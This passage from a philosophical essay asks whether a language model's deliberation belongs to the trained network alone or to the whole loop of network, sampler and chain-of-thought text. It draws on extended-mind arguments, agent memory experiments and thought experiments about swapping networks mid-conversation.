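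Drawing this distinction concedes a lot to the network view. When one model reasons better than another, the reason is usually in its weights, and a developer who wants better deliberation is right to spend most of the effort on training. The distinction also doesn't prove that the text is part of the deliberating. Swimming takes water, but we say that the swimmer swims. A defender of the network view can likewise say that the network deliberates, even though it needs text to do so.

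The comparison fails on memory. A swimmer's body keeps track of the stroke, and the brain of someone who deliberates for an hour keeps track of the deliberation. A language model's weights are the same after a chain of thought as before it, and only the text and the cache hold the options the model has considered so far. This is also a problem for the idea that the network deliberates over many passes. One network may serve thousands of users at once, so a pass on a tax question can come between two passes on a chess problem. The text that the two chess passes share must be what makes them parts of the same deliberation, because the network is the same in all three passes.

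A defender could accept this and say that the network carries on thousands of deliberations at once, some of which reach opposite conclusions. This position is coherent, though it makes the network quite unlike a person making up their mind. It also means that we need the text to tell the deliberations apart.

Reinforcement learning gives another reason not to separate the network from the loop. The training software runs the whole loop, in which the sampler picks tokens and the network reads them back, and adjusts the weights based on the result. It therefore favours weights that work well when the network reads its own output. For example, this training can reinforce a network's ability to spot its own written mistakes only because the network reads what it has written.

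This point also has limits. Base models learn mainly by predicting existing text, without generating any, and the experiment by Venhoff and colleagues suggests that they pick up checking and backtracking this way. Much of that text does consist of people working things out step by step, so the networks learn to continue reasoning that is already on the page. But even a perfect fit between two things does not make them parts of one process, just as years of practice fit a violinist's hands to the violin without making the violin part of the violinist.

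Serial depth is the clearest obstacle to the network view. Sheffield and colleagues point out that developers can calculate the depth available between readable steps before training begins, based on the network's design, the training recipe and how they plan to run the model. Better weights can use that depth more effectively but can't increase it.

In practice, networks may fall short of this limit because they fail to learn to use the depth they have. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes training models on planning problems that they had to solve in a single pass. Each model saw problems of only one depth and received a useful signal only when it got every step right, so it could not learn from easier problems first. Under these conditions, both small networks and large pretrained models discovered only fairly shallow plans. But in earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, even small networks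 learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in one pass with almost perfect accuracy when trained on a mix of shallow and deep problems.

Most everyday plans require fewer than fifteen steps. A network that looks that far ahead along several routes and picks the one that reaches the goal would be comparing courses of several steps, so it might meet even Sloman's stricter standard without generating any text. The limit on depth therefore rules out the network view only for comparisons too long to complete in one forward pass, and that length depends on the network's design and how well it has learned to use its layers.

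Where deliberation happens can differ from one task to another. Wang presents internal states as the default place to look for reasoning, but accepts that written steps can matter most when a task forces the model to work through explicit intermediate results. The location can also change for the same task as models improve. One model may solve a problem only by writing out and rejecting several approaches, while its successor solves it in a single pass. If the successor still compares the approaches internally, the network view is right about that case. If it simply recognises the best one, it no longer needs to deliberate.

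## The argument from notebooks and tools

Some philosophers argue that a person's notepad can be part of their thinking. If they are right, calling a chain of thought a notepad does not by itself put it outside the thinking. Their reasoning is the basis of the best-known argument for the loop view.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare three people who have to judge whether a shape on a screen will fit into a socket. The first rotates the shape mentally. The second can press a button to rotate it on the screen. The third has a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Most of us would count the implant's work as part of the third person's thinking. The computer does the same work, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull.

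Players of the video game Tetris can rotate a shape with a button or in their heads. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a 90-degree turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to move it into place.

Clark and Chalmers base a general rule, known as the *parity principle*, on such cases. They argue that if a part of the world does something we would readily count as part of a person's thinking had it happened in the head, it is part of that person's thinking.

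Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. They hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. Otto's use of the notebook meets four conditions: he rarely acts on such matters without consulting it, he can reach its contents easily, he automatically endorses what he reads there, and each entry is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They regard the first three conditions as crucial and the fourth as arguable.

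An earlier version of the idea appeared in AI research. Chapter 6 of Sloman's *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978) counts parts of the environment, such as diaries, as parts of the mind.

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Alan Turing analysed a human "computer", a person who calculates with pencil and squared paper. The symbols in view and the person's state of mind together determine the next step. Turing then showed that a written note could replace the state of mind, because the person could stop after any step and leave instructions for continuing. A language model depends on its text in much the same way. Although Turing was defining computation rather than locating minds, his analysis treats the person and the paper as one process.

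### The argument for the loop

The parity principle needs some adaptation for language models, which have no head. The network is the nearest equivalent, so the argument for the loop view substitutes the network for the head.

1. If something outside the network does work that we would count as part of deliberating if it happened inside the network, then it is part of the deliberating.
2. Deliberating requires a memory for building temporary structures and holding rival plans, and we would count such a memory as part of the deliberating if it were inside the network.
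3. In some chains of thought, the text serves as this memory. The loop writes proposals and objections into it, later passes read them, and the comparison settles the answer.
4. The sampler turns the network's probabilities into definite proposals, which we would also count as part of the deliberating if it happened inside the network.
5. In these chains of thought, therefore, the text and the sampler are parts of the deliberating, and the whole loop is what deliberates.

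The first premise adapts Clark and Chalmers, and the requirement in the second premise comes from Sloman. Lewandowski and colleagues treat the text as a model's memory, and Bogdan and colleagues show through resampling experiments that the sentences a model writes can change its answer. None of them defends the whole argument.

A thought experiment supports the second premise. Suppose a developer replaced the written text with internal vectors that stored the same proposals and objections, and the model reached the same answers by the same comparisons. It would be strange to say that the memory became part of the deliberation only after this change. The change is also fairly small, since designs that feed back vectors already exist.

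The fourth premise is less secure, especially for a random sampler. If someone tosses a coin to decide between two jobs, the toss seems to replace deliberation. But if the toss only decides which job to think about first, it can be part of a longer deliberation. A sampler that picks "13" as the first number to try is more like the second toss, because later passes can still reject that number.

The argument also depends on how closely an outside process must resemble an inside one. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that parity arguments either lead to "cognitive bloat", in which far too much counts as part of the mind, or cannot settle how finely to compare the two. On a fine comparison, human working memory and a context are very different, because working memory holds only a few items and loses them quickly, while a context can keep thousands of words exactly.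 The second premise avoids part of this problem because it compares the text with what deliberation requires rather than with human memory. A critic can still say that Sloman's requirement is too coarse.

### Does a context meet Otto's conditions?

A model's context meets the condition of constancy more fully than Otto's notebook does, because the network takes in the context on every pass, while Otto sometimes acts without consulting the notebook. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, gives evidence that models also use the context, retrieving intermediate results from their own earlier text and carrying them forward.

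However, Otto keeps his notebook for years, while a chain of thought may be gone when the conversation ends. This would matter if the chain of thought were supposed to hold lasting beliefs, but a deliberation needs its working memory only until it is over. In this respect, a chain of thought is more like the shape on the screen than the notebook.

The context meets the condition of easy access only partly. Attention can reach any earlier token within a single pass, but what it retrieves may not be enough. Gemini 3, for example, still made mistakes in the guessing game after writing down its secret number. Clark and Chalmers allow for imperfect access. They imagine Lucy, whose brain has only a weak link to its own memory, and say that she still believes what she remembers as long as she can retrieve it. They would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle to retrieve it and sometimes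 failed. By the same standard, a short note near the end of a context meets the condition more clearly than a fact that the network would have to piece together from hundreds of edits.

Automatic endorsement is the condition that a context most clearly fails. Models sometimes accept whatever the text contains, including the mistakes that Lanham and colleagues planted, but reasoning models also reject their own proposals and correct planted errors. Later computation can also ignore what the model has written, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out in its analysis of the loop as a Turing machine with several tapes.

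However, Clark and Chalmers proposed automatic endorsement as a condition for beliefs. For deliberation, the text instead has to make a proposal available for later passes to accept, develop or reject. A person deciding between two jobs has to keep both in mind without endorsing either. Similarly, if a model endorsed everything it wrote, it could never write down an option and then reject it. The best examples of deliberation in chains of thought are therefore places where the model doesn't automatically endorse what it has written. Ordinary memory works like this too, since people often recall something and then doubt it.

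Whether a context meets the condition of past endorsement depends on what endorsement means. Conscious endorsement would require models to be conscious, and the loop view leaves open whether they are. In a weaker sense, the network endorses a token by giving it a high probability. Much of what a model writes would be endorsed in this sense, but a random sampler sometimes picks an unlikely token, and the context also includes user messages and search results that the model didn't write. The handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted usually had less effect than the model's own, so a sentence's origin can make a practical difference.

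Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that this fourth condition creates a dilemma for Clark and Chalmers. If they drop it, anyone who can call directory assistance believes all the listed phone numbers, since the operator is always available and callers automatically accept the answers. If they keep it, a belief depends on conscious endorsement, which happens inside the person. The boundary between inside and outside would then matter, and the notebook seems more like a tool than part of the mind.

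The loop view is less vulnerable to the first half of the dilemma because it is about an activity, not a stock of beliefs. A directory that nobody has consulted plays no part in anyone's deliberation, even if someone has endorsed its contents. But this reply doesn't cover a directory that someone consults while deciding whom to invite to dinner.

### An original part, not an extension

A second argument for the loop view does not rest on parity. Without his notebook, Otto could still deliberate a little. He could weigh the museum against a walk in the park even if he had forgotten both addresses, so the notebook at best extends someone who could already deliberate.

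Without the loop, a language model makes a single pass, which yields one set of probabilities for the next token. In the puzzle about 24, no first step has been proposed at that point, and no later pass can reject one. Antikythera's *Generality* similarly describes a neural network as responding by reflex when it has to answer at once, but able to generate plans, speculations and counterfactuals for itself when it has time.

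If a comparison is too long for the network to make in one pass, the text is part of the deliberator from the start, just as a duet includes both singers from the start. The text was not added to a smaller deliberator that was already making the comparison.

This argument needs more than the fact that the text is necessary for deliberation, since people also need oxygen to deliberate. The text holds the options that the system compares, while oxygen only keeps the comparison going.

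Clark and Chalmers consider the "Naked Mind" objection, that real thinking belongs only to the resources a person can always bring to a task. They reply that outside resources can be reliably available too. A person can still think impressively without those outside resources. A language model without its loop has a great deal of knowledge and skill in its weights, but it can use them for only one pass through the network.

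How far this argument applies depends on what a network can do in one pass, which is an empirical question. If a network can compare two fifteen-step routes internally, it can deliberate a little without written text, and the text would then extend the network much as a notebook extends Otto. GPT-6 Astra's success without written working is a reason to take this possibility more seriously.

The argument is therefore strongest for older or smaller models and for long comparisons. As models improve, it will apply to fewer tasks, unless the tasks also become more demanding. Where it fails, defenders of the loop view have to rely on parity instead to explain why the text is part of the deliberation.

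### Close contact and borrowed meaning

Critics of the extended mind accept that people depend heavily on notebooks but deny that this makes notebooks parts of minds. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, illustrate the objection with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of ignoring what goes on inside an object and looking only at how it interacts with a thinker. Philosophers call this mistake the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, because it infers that something is part of a process from the fact that it interacts closely with that process.

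Rupert criticises a related inference, that whatever we need to know about to understand something is part of it. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland fully, a historian has to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

These objections succeed against a careless version of the loop view. The experiments on chains of thought show that the text causes the answer, but this is not enough to make the text part of the deliberation. The user's question also causes the answer, and the loop view does not count it as a deliberator. A thermostat affects the temperature it later measures, but the air in the room does not deliberate with it, so feedback is not enough either.

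The better version of the argument relies on what the text does, not on how closely it interacts with the network. Asking whether the text itself thinks is also a mistake, because the parts of a deliberating system need not deliberate by themselves. No single neuron in the mathematician's head thinks that 2 + 2 = 4, even though neurons are parts of the system that does think it.

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark argues that Adams and Aizawa's criticisms fail to undermine the extended mind. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the coupling-constitution fallacy, but they add that a mind spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. A chain of thought that retracts a claim and repairs the consequences at least resembles this. Whether it amounts to taking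 responsibility is close to Keshet's question about recognising reasons as reasons. The working definition of deliberation does not require a system to take responsibility in this sense.

Adams and Aizawa also have an objection about meaning. Marks on paper mean something only because people use them to mean it, whereas thoughts, in their view, have meaning of their own. If real thinking requires that kind of meaning, a notebook can't be part of it.

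Theiner (2007), in *Where Syllogistic Reasoning Happens*, replies with an example of two students who solve logic problems on paper. One writes out sentences and applies formal rules to them. The other draws overlapping circles for groups and crosses for individuals. This student's brain can treat the circles as hoops and the crosses as nails. If a nail stops two hoops from coming apart, some members of one group must belong to the other. Theiner argues that the brain by itself is handling hoops and nails, and that the diagram makes this logical reasoning. Since the diagram can guide the student's behaviour only through the brain, he concludes that neither reasons about logic without the other.

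The example does not quite refute the objection. The student presumably also knows what the circles stand for, and Adams and Aizawa could say that this knowledge supplies the logical meaning from inside the head. Theiner's argument works only if the student has no such internal representation.

For language models, the objection about meaning gives little reason to prefer the network view to the loop view. If the network's internal states have meaning of their own, the written text may get its meaning partly from them, and the critic has to explain why borrowed meaning disqualifies a memory. If the internal states, like the text, have meaning only for human interpreters, the objection counts against machine deliberation of every kind.

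Human readers also may not determine everything that matters about the text. Levy and colleagues imagine a function that writes every number ten too high. It still uses its numbers correctly, although a reader would misunderstand them. Someone who thinks meaning comes from use could say the loop gives its text some meaning of its own, though Adams and Aizawa would be unlikely to accept this.

### A tool for a mind that stays inside

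Rupert offers an alternative, *embedded cognition*, in which thinking depends heavily on the surroundings, in ways that psychologists used to underestimate, but takes place inside the organism. For example, someone in a room with one friend doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room to find the friend. They only need to know that the friend is the only other thing moving and look for signs of life. The room makes the task easier without becoming part of the person's mind.

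Rupert argues that treating a notebook as a tool explains the same facts as treating it as part of the mind. When two theories do equally well, he argues, we should keep the one that changes less of what we already believe, and the idea that minds spread into notebooks changes a lot. Applied to a language model, his view would mean that the network thinks and the text is an unusually useful tool.

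Rupert also denies that outside records are enough like memory to belong to the same kind. To follow a conversation, people keep a running model of what everyone has said. He imagines someone trying to do this on paper, writing frantically and flipping back through the pages, and points out that this would ruin the conversation. Whether the conversation succeeds depends on using internal memory, so a theory of conversation has to treat the two kinds of storage differently.

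Both points are much weaker when the thinker is a language model. Rupert can appeal to the established view that people's minds are inside them, but no view about which part of a language model does the thinking is equally established. When people say that a chatbot reasoned badly, they usually mean the system that produced the answer, not a file of weights. A cautious theorist therefore has no obvious reason to start by assuming that the network does the thinking.

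The point about memory may even favour the loop view. A person has a working memory even without paper, but a standard language model's working memory is its context, together with the cache that the network computes from it. The model follows a conversation by rereading the transcript on every pass, a method that Rupert finds hopeless for people. We therefore can't explain how a model keeps track of a discussion by treating the text as a minor aid to some other memory.

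A follower of Rupert could still redescribe all of this in embedded terms, with the network as a mind that forgets everything after each pass and relies on a tool to remind it. No experiment described so far rules this out. But a mind that lasts for one pass would then have to carry out comparisons that take hundreds of passes. It seems simpler to attribute each comparison to the system that lasts throughout it.

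### Language models as inner speech

Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, rejects the network view for a different reason. He thinks a language model on its own is the wrong place to look for reasoning or agency, and suggests treating it as a possible source of inner speech within a larger system. The idea of thinking as silent talk goes back to Plato, who has Socrates describe thought as a conversation the soul holds with itself.

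Buckner draws on Lev Vygotsky, a developmental psychologist who argued that talking to themselves helps children solve problems. A child learning to tie shoelaces can recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the steps in order. Later the child mutters the words, and eventually says them only silently. Adults still seem to depend on inner speech for some tasks. Adults who had to repeat distracting sentences got worse at orienting themselves when this required combining the geometry of a room with other information.

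Buckner thinks a language model could play a similar role for other modules that handle perception, memory, imagination and action. He describes Inner Monologue, a Google robot system in which a language model plans while other components report what the camera sees and whether the last action succeeded. Every component adds sentences to one shared prompt. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave the system a hint about why the lift failed, the language model proposed finding a lighter block.

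Buckner agrees with the loop view that the trained network is only part of the thinker, but differs on how much else is necessary. He says that pure language models lack memories that last from one conversation to the next, consistent goals, and the ability to imagine situations they have never encountered. He adds that they switch between incompatible opinions when a user keeps objecting. He applies this description to models like GPT-3 and acknowledges that it may not fit more recent ones.

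These shortcomings matter a great deal for whether a language model is an agent, but less for whether a particular chain of thought is a deliberation. A person with severe amnesia can still compare two dishes on a menu, and someone who gives in too easily to objections has still deliberated, though rather badly. The lack of imagination is more relevant, because deliberating means representing possibilities that are not actual. But a model can represent such possibilities in its text when the problem can be put into words. Buckner himself says that a scratchpad or an editable context could let a model use its own language as memory for planning and for criticising earlier steps. The components of the Google robot also communicate through a shared text.

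### Models that look things up

Many commercial systems can also search the web or run other programs. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott therefore distinguishes a language model from a software tool that contains one. Trott connects the question of which one people are assessing to the idea of the extended mind.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) examine Digital Andy, a system of this sort that they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. Its database holds 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words in total. When a user asks a question, an ordinary program finds the most relevant passages and puts them into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which writes the answer. The database looks a lot like the notebook in Clark's own Otto example.

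Smart and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Digital Andy probably does not qualify as an extended system. Their first worry was that the database might be redundant. When asked who Otto is, GPT-3.5 without the database commented on the Germanic origins of the name. When told to answer as Andy Clark, still without the database, it identified the right Otto, so the information must already have been in its weights. Smart and colleagues do not think this redundancy disqualifies the database. If Inga used a notebook to find an address she could also have remembered, the notebook would still be guiding her. It would stop counting only if she looked up the address and then ignored it. The same test applies to a chain of thought. Even if a model can solve a problem without writing, the text may still have guided its answer when it did write.

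They based their verdict on the second worry, the *agency problem*. Unlike Otto, who chooses to open his notebook, GPT-3.5 does not choose to search the database. The surrounding program receives the question, runs the search, calls the language model and displays the answer, so one could just as well say that the language model extends the program. The verdict is mainly the lead author's, since the three researchers disagree about how much this problem matters.

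They expect newer systems to do better. In *active retrieval*, a system makes a first attempt at an answer and searches only if the token probabilities suggest that the model is unlikely to answer well from its weights alone. Other models request a search or a calculation while working, without being explicitly told to. These cases look more like Otto reaching for his notebook.

The agency problem is awkward for anyone who identifies the thinker with the network. When a model consults a notebook, the network only produces probabilities. The sampler turns them into a written request, and other software carries it out. Even in an ordinary chain of thought, software has to call the network again for every token. If the thinker must start each consultation itself, the network never meets this condition. The loop comes closer to meeting it, because the loop writes the search request, often after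 several steps leading up to it, and the results are added to the context it reads next.

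## How far the deliberating system reaches

Suppose a coding agent has to choose between two designs for a database. It keeps notes in a file, searches the web for speed tests, runs a trial program and asks a second model for criticism. Halfway through, its user sends a message about the budget. If the text in the agent's context is part of the deliberating system, then the notes, the web pages, the second model and even the user may seem to be equally part of it. This problem is called cognitive bloat. Without a principled boundary, a thinking system would include everything it consults.

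Trott raises the problem that if a language model can use a search engine, every page in the engine's index might be part of the system, and if it can run Python code, all of Python might be too. Trott suggests asking which components mattered for a particular operation, rather than what belongs to a mind in general. For a web search, the system would then include the pages the agent opened but not the rest of the web. The suggestion draws on research into *distributed cognition*, which can treat a ship and the people navigating it as one system.

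This approach suits researchers who want to explain behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where language models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once explicit reasoning and verification steps were added. An explanation of the better play has to include those steps.

A test that counts only what the agent used excludes most of the internet but still includes too much. A voter may read a newspaper before an election, but the newspaper is not part of the voter's deliberation. A good test has to distinguish what informs a comparison from what carries it out.

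### Speed as a test

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, propose a test based on speed. They treat each call to the language model as one reasoning step and ask how often the agent can afford to look something up during a step. Let *r* be the time a step takes without lookups, *c* the time per lookup, and *f* the number of lookups per step. If lookups may take up at most a share β of the total time, then $fc \le \beta(r + fc)$, so the largest affordable number is

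$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{r}{c}.$$

With β = 0.1 and *r* = 1 second, the first fraction is 1/9. If each lookup takes 116.6 microseconds, the number of lookups per step is (1/9) × (1 / 0.0001166) ≈ 953. The table compares three arrangements. In each one, software turns the query into a vector, called an *embedding*, so that the store can search by meaning.

| Store | Where the embedding happens | Time per lookup | Affordable lookups per step |
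|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's own program | Same computer | 116.6 µs | About 953 |
| Inside the agent's own program | Over a network | 202 ms | 0.55 |
| In the cloud | Over a network | 312 ms | 0.36 |

An agent that can make fewer than one lookup per step has to ration its use of the store. Khan and Lipizzi connect this with Clark and Chalmers's conditions that Otto's notebook be constantly and easily available. They argue that a store is eligible to be part of an agent's working memory if using it takes little time compared with a reasoning step. Otto needs seconds to find a page, so by this standard his notebook is long-term memory.

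Khan and Lipizzi also tested whether speed affects what an agent does. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, sorted 24 security alerts in four batches. Half the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones, and the models could see only their last four exchanges. Whenever a model decided to investigate an alert, a program checked a store of past investigations for a match. The checks for each batch had a combined limit of 100 milliseconds, after which the models continued without them.

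With no added delay, the models repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations. With a delay of 30 milliseconds per lookup they repeated 4.0 to 4.4 on average, and with 110 milliseconds, when no lookup fitted within the limit, they repeated 7.2. The store would have returned the same results in every condition, so the extra mistakes were all due to missed checks.

This is good evidence that slow memory can make an agent perform worse under a deadline, but it doesn't show that speed determines what belongs to the agent. When the researchers raised the limit to 500 milliseconds, GPT-5 nano repeated only 1.6 investigations even with the 110-millisecond delay. Copying the store's contents into the context once per batch also kept repeats low, at 0.4 to 0.6. A slow store can therefore do nearly the same job as a fast one if its contents reach the context in time.

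The test also makes the boundary depend on how fast the network is. A store with a 312-millisecond lookup passes once a reasoning step takes about 2.8 seconds. If a developer then installed a network twice as fast, the same store would fail, even if the agent consulted it as before. Khan and Lipizzi accept this consequence because they think working memory is always relative to the pace of the thinker. That is reasonable for working memory, but deliberation can be slow. Someone playing chess by post may spend days on a move and keep all the analysis in a notebook. The notebook still counts as part of the deliberation because the player reads it before deciding.

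Khan and Lipizzi agree that speed is not enough, because the agent also has to consult the store. In another of their experiments, agents planning a trip had to recall five requirements that had dropped out of their context. The agents saved up to 17 notes in a fast store, often including several copies of the same requirement. They read the store only once, and a reading returned at most eight notes. On average, they recalled 3.6 to 4.8 of the five requirements, although the store held every requirement they missed.

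The security program avoids this problem because it checks the store before every investigation, without needing a request from the model. Khan and Lipizzi regard it as their clearest case of extended working memory. But the program only looks for a match and blocks the action if it finds one. In Sloman's terms this is one reaction blocking another, so it is not deliberation, even if the store counts as memory.

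### Organisation and actual use

Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, considers how an agent's memory is organised. Suppose an agent can read one page at a time from a store of *N* pages. If it knows nothing about their order, it has to read (*N* + 1)/2 pages on average to find a particular entry. If the store has an index in which each page points to *b* others, the agent needs at most

$$\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$$

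page reads, where the brackets mean rounding up. The difference grows when an agent adds a page at every step and also has to find an earlier one. Over 1,000 steps, it could need about 500,000 page reads without an index, but at most 3,000 with an index in which each page points to 100 others.

To test this, Mainen had GPT-4o-mini find the four-letter code that belonged to a random number. The table shows the results for a store of 500 entries, with ten on each page.

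| Organisation | Median pages read | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 21 | 94% |
| Sorted, no index | 21 | 97% |
| Sorted, with an index | 1 | 94% |
| Sorted, with a scrambled index | 15.5 | 58% |

With the scrambled index, the model went to the wrong pages and its accuracy dropped. This shows that the model was using the index, much as planted mistakes show that a model is using its written steps. GPT-5.4, a better model, depended less on the index. It could search the sorted pages by repeatedly halving the range, which took a median of five page reads, compared with one when it used the index.

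Models sometimes skipped the store. When Mainen replaced the random codes with encyclopedia facts and used a two-level index, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 90% with 100 entries to 27% with 200. In most runs with 200 entries, it used up its 100,000-token allowance, typically without opening a page of facts. Mainen attributes this to the model recognising the topics and answering from its training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model got every answer right on the same kind of facts with a one-level index. Familiar content seems to have caused trouble mainly when reaching the right page took more steps.

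Mainen concludes that a model which ignores its store because it "already knows" the answer is a closed system rather than an extended one. This seems right, and it means that the same agent with the same files can be extended for one question and closed for the next. Whether the model uses the store is a better test of whether the store is part of the system than how well it is organised. Organisation, like speed, mainly affects how much work it takes to reach something. A person with a messy pile of notes may deliberate slowly, but the notes are still part of the process.

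Using something is not enough to make it part of the deliberating system. Finding the code for a number doesn't involve choosing between options, and a person can use a phone book without it being part of how they weigh options.

### Holding the comparison

The working definition of deliberation suggests a narrower rule than any of these authors give. Something outside the network is part of a particular deliberation if it stores the options being compared or the judgments made about them so far, or if it helps develop or judge those options. To apply the rule, one can imagine pausing the agent halfway and asking where the unfinished comparison is stored and what was carrying it out.

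The notes file of the agent choosing a database is part of the deliberating system if it lists the two designs with the objections to each, and if the agent reads and revises it while deciding. If the software clears the context when it fills up, the file may be the only place where the comparison still exists. A file of old notes on an unrelated project is not part of the system, even if the agent can open it quickly.

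The web pages with speed tests are not part of the deliberating system either, because their contents would be the same if the agent had never started. When the agent opens a page, software copies the text into the context, and the copy can then be part of the comparison. Similarly, a voter's memory of an article can be part of the voter's deliberation, but the newspaper is not. If the page already ranks the two designs and the agent adopts that ranking, the page's author made the comparison.

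The trial program is different because running it can work out what would happen under one of the designs. Someone planning in their head does the same kind of work when they follow a plan's consequences. The run is therefore part of the deliberation, but the Python language as a whole is not. A call to a second model counts if that model criticises the designs, but not if it only translates an error message.

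The user's message about the budget supplies a fact, as the web pages do. But if the user argues for one design and the agent answers with objections, the options and judgments are divided between the user and the loop, and the two deliberate together. One deliberating system can be part of a larger one, just as a committee deliberates and each member can also deliberate separately.

Under this rule, the boundary of the system can move from one minute to the next, as the agent opens a file or calls another model. Someone who thinks that only a lasting, well-defined thing can have thoughts will see this as a reason to attribute them to the network alone, since its boundary stays the same. The objection is less serious if deliberation is an activity, like a discussion. People can join and leave a discussion, and we can still say who is taking part at any given point.

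### One conversation on many servers

Even the machinery that runs the network may change in the middle of a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote the philosopher Jonathan Birch's example of a conversation whose ten interactions might be processed in ten data centres, with one step in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and another in Texas. Many models also consist of sub-networks, only some of which are active at a time. Birch concludes that the companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion, because nothing except the written record lasts through the whole conversation.

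Birch compares this with a clinic where patients see a different doctor at every visit. They are still different doctors even if each receives a full transcript of earlier appointments. He also argues that the network's internal state at one step does little to determine its state at the next, especially when the sampler is random.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, replies that a random choice need not break the connection. Suppose someone lists several things to do, gives each a probability and commits to whichever one a random draw selects. If the draw selects a walk, the person who takes the walk is still carrying out the plan of the person who wrote the list. The post adds that the comparison with doctors would be fairer if every doctor had the same brain and history of experiences.

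This reply is stronger because a new server with the same weights can rebuild the cache from the text. It is as if each new doctor, on reading the notes, had every thought that the previous doctor had while writing them. Ordinary notes don't do this, so Birch's analogy is weak for a conversation that moves between copies of one network. It fits much better when a different network takes over.

Keeling and Street think Birch is looking for the companion in the wrong place. They argue that a character emerges in the conversation between the user and one or more networks, not inside any network. They rely on *interpretationism*, the view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to predict its behaviour. The title of their paper refers to a film in which a stranded man befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. If two people disagree about whether a chatbot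 character will refuse a request, they can ask it and see who is right, but they would have no way to settle a disagreement about Wilson's moods.

If the character is in the conversation, switching servers makes no difference as long as the new network is an exact copy. Keeling and Street think a sufficiently similar network would also preserve the character, such as a smaller model trained to imitate the first. The character would end only if the replacement could not portray it faithfully. They argue that this view is plausible if interpretationism is true, but they do not argue for interpretationism itself.

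Chalmers reaches a similar result by asking what a user's conversational partner could be. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), Chalmers concludes that the partner is a *thread*, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation history from the one before. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out three alternatives. The partner can't be the trained weights, because they compute nothing until hardware runs them. It can't be a particular piece of hardware, because one machine handles many conversations and a conversation can move between machines. It also can't be one model running on changing hardware, because a company can switch models during a conversation, apparently without destroying the partner.

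The forum post illustrates this kind of virtual entity with Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may store and update the cart, but a customer can still put things in it and find them there later.

The loop view assumes less than either of these accounts. A chain of thought about the puzzle of making 24 may involve no character, but its steps belong together because later passes use what earlier ones wrote. Even if Birch is right that no companion persists, the loop could still have compared several first moves.

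### Changing the network or the text halfway through

Suppose network A works on the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13. It writes that 13 + 10 = 23 leads nowhere and suggests starting with 10 − 4 = 6. Then an operator replaces A with network B, which another company trained. B reads the text, calculates that 13 − 9 = 4, and answers that 6 × 4 = 24.

B can't use A's cache, because the two networks represent text differently. It has to compute its own cache from the words, so it continues only the written part of the comparison. Anything A computed but didn't write down is lost, including how close A came to choosing another first step.

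In another version, A stays in place but the user edits the text, inserting the false claim that no solution can start with 10 − 4. The software recomputes the cache from that point on, so A has no trace of the unedited text. A continues as if the claim were true, tries a few other first steps and reports that it found no solution.

The table applies each view to both cases. Chalmers, Keeling and Street, and Birch write about conversational partners, not single chains of thought, so the last three rows extend what they say.

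| View | B replaces A | The user edits the text |
|---|---|---|
| Network view | A and B each did part of the work, and neither made the whole comparison | A deliberated throughout, using altered notes |
| Loop view | One deliberation continued with a new part | The loop deliberated, but the user supplied one of its judgments |
| Chalmers: threads | The same virtual entity continued, because B received the history | The same entity probably continued, with a false memory |
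| Keeling and Street: characters | The character, if there was one, continued if B could portray it | The character continued unless the edit changed it abruptly |
| Birch: no persisting companion | Nobody was there throughout, even before the swap | Nobody was there throughout, with or without the edit |

The network view can account for the swap without contradiction. It can say that each network did part of the thinking, as two detectives do when one retires and the other solves the case from the files. But the reasoning involved rejecting one first step in favour of another and then confirming the choice, and neither network did all of that. A defender of the network view has to say either that the two networks deliberated jointly, which makes it hard to exclude their shared text from the deliberating system, or that nothing made the whole comparison.

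Defenders of the loop view have to explain how one loop can continue when network B replaces network A, given how much of the skill is in the weights. The best answer is that a process can survive a change of parts, as a committee's discussion does when a substitute replaces a member. This holds only if B uses what A wrote. If B ignores the text and recognises the solution at once, A's deliberation stopped at the switch. An experimenter could check by changing A's half of the chain of thought and seeing whether B's answer changes.

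Congdon extends the swap to two imagined models that take turns after every token. Congdon expects the result to be coherent but has not tried it, and concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens. A single token is too small a unit for deliberation, because comparing two options can take hundreds of tokens. The experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, in which a trained model steered a base model while the base model wrote, is close to a real case. Neither network produced the reasoning alone, so it is natural to describe the two networks and their text as one system.

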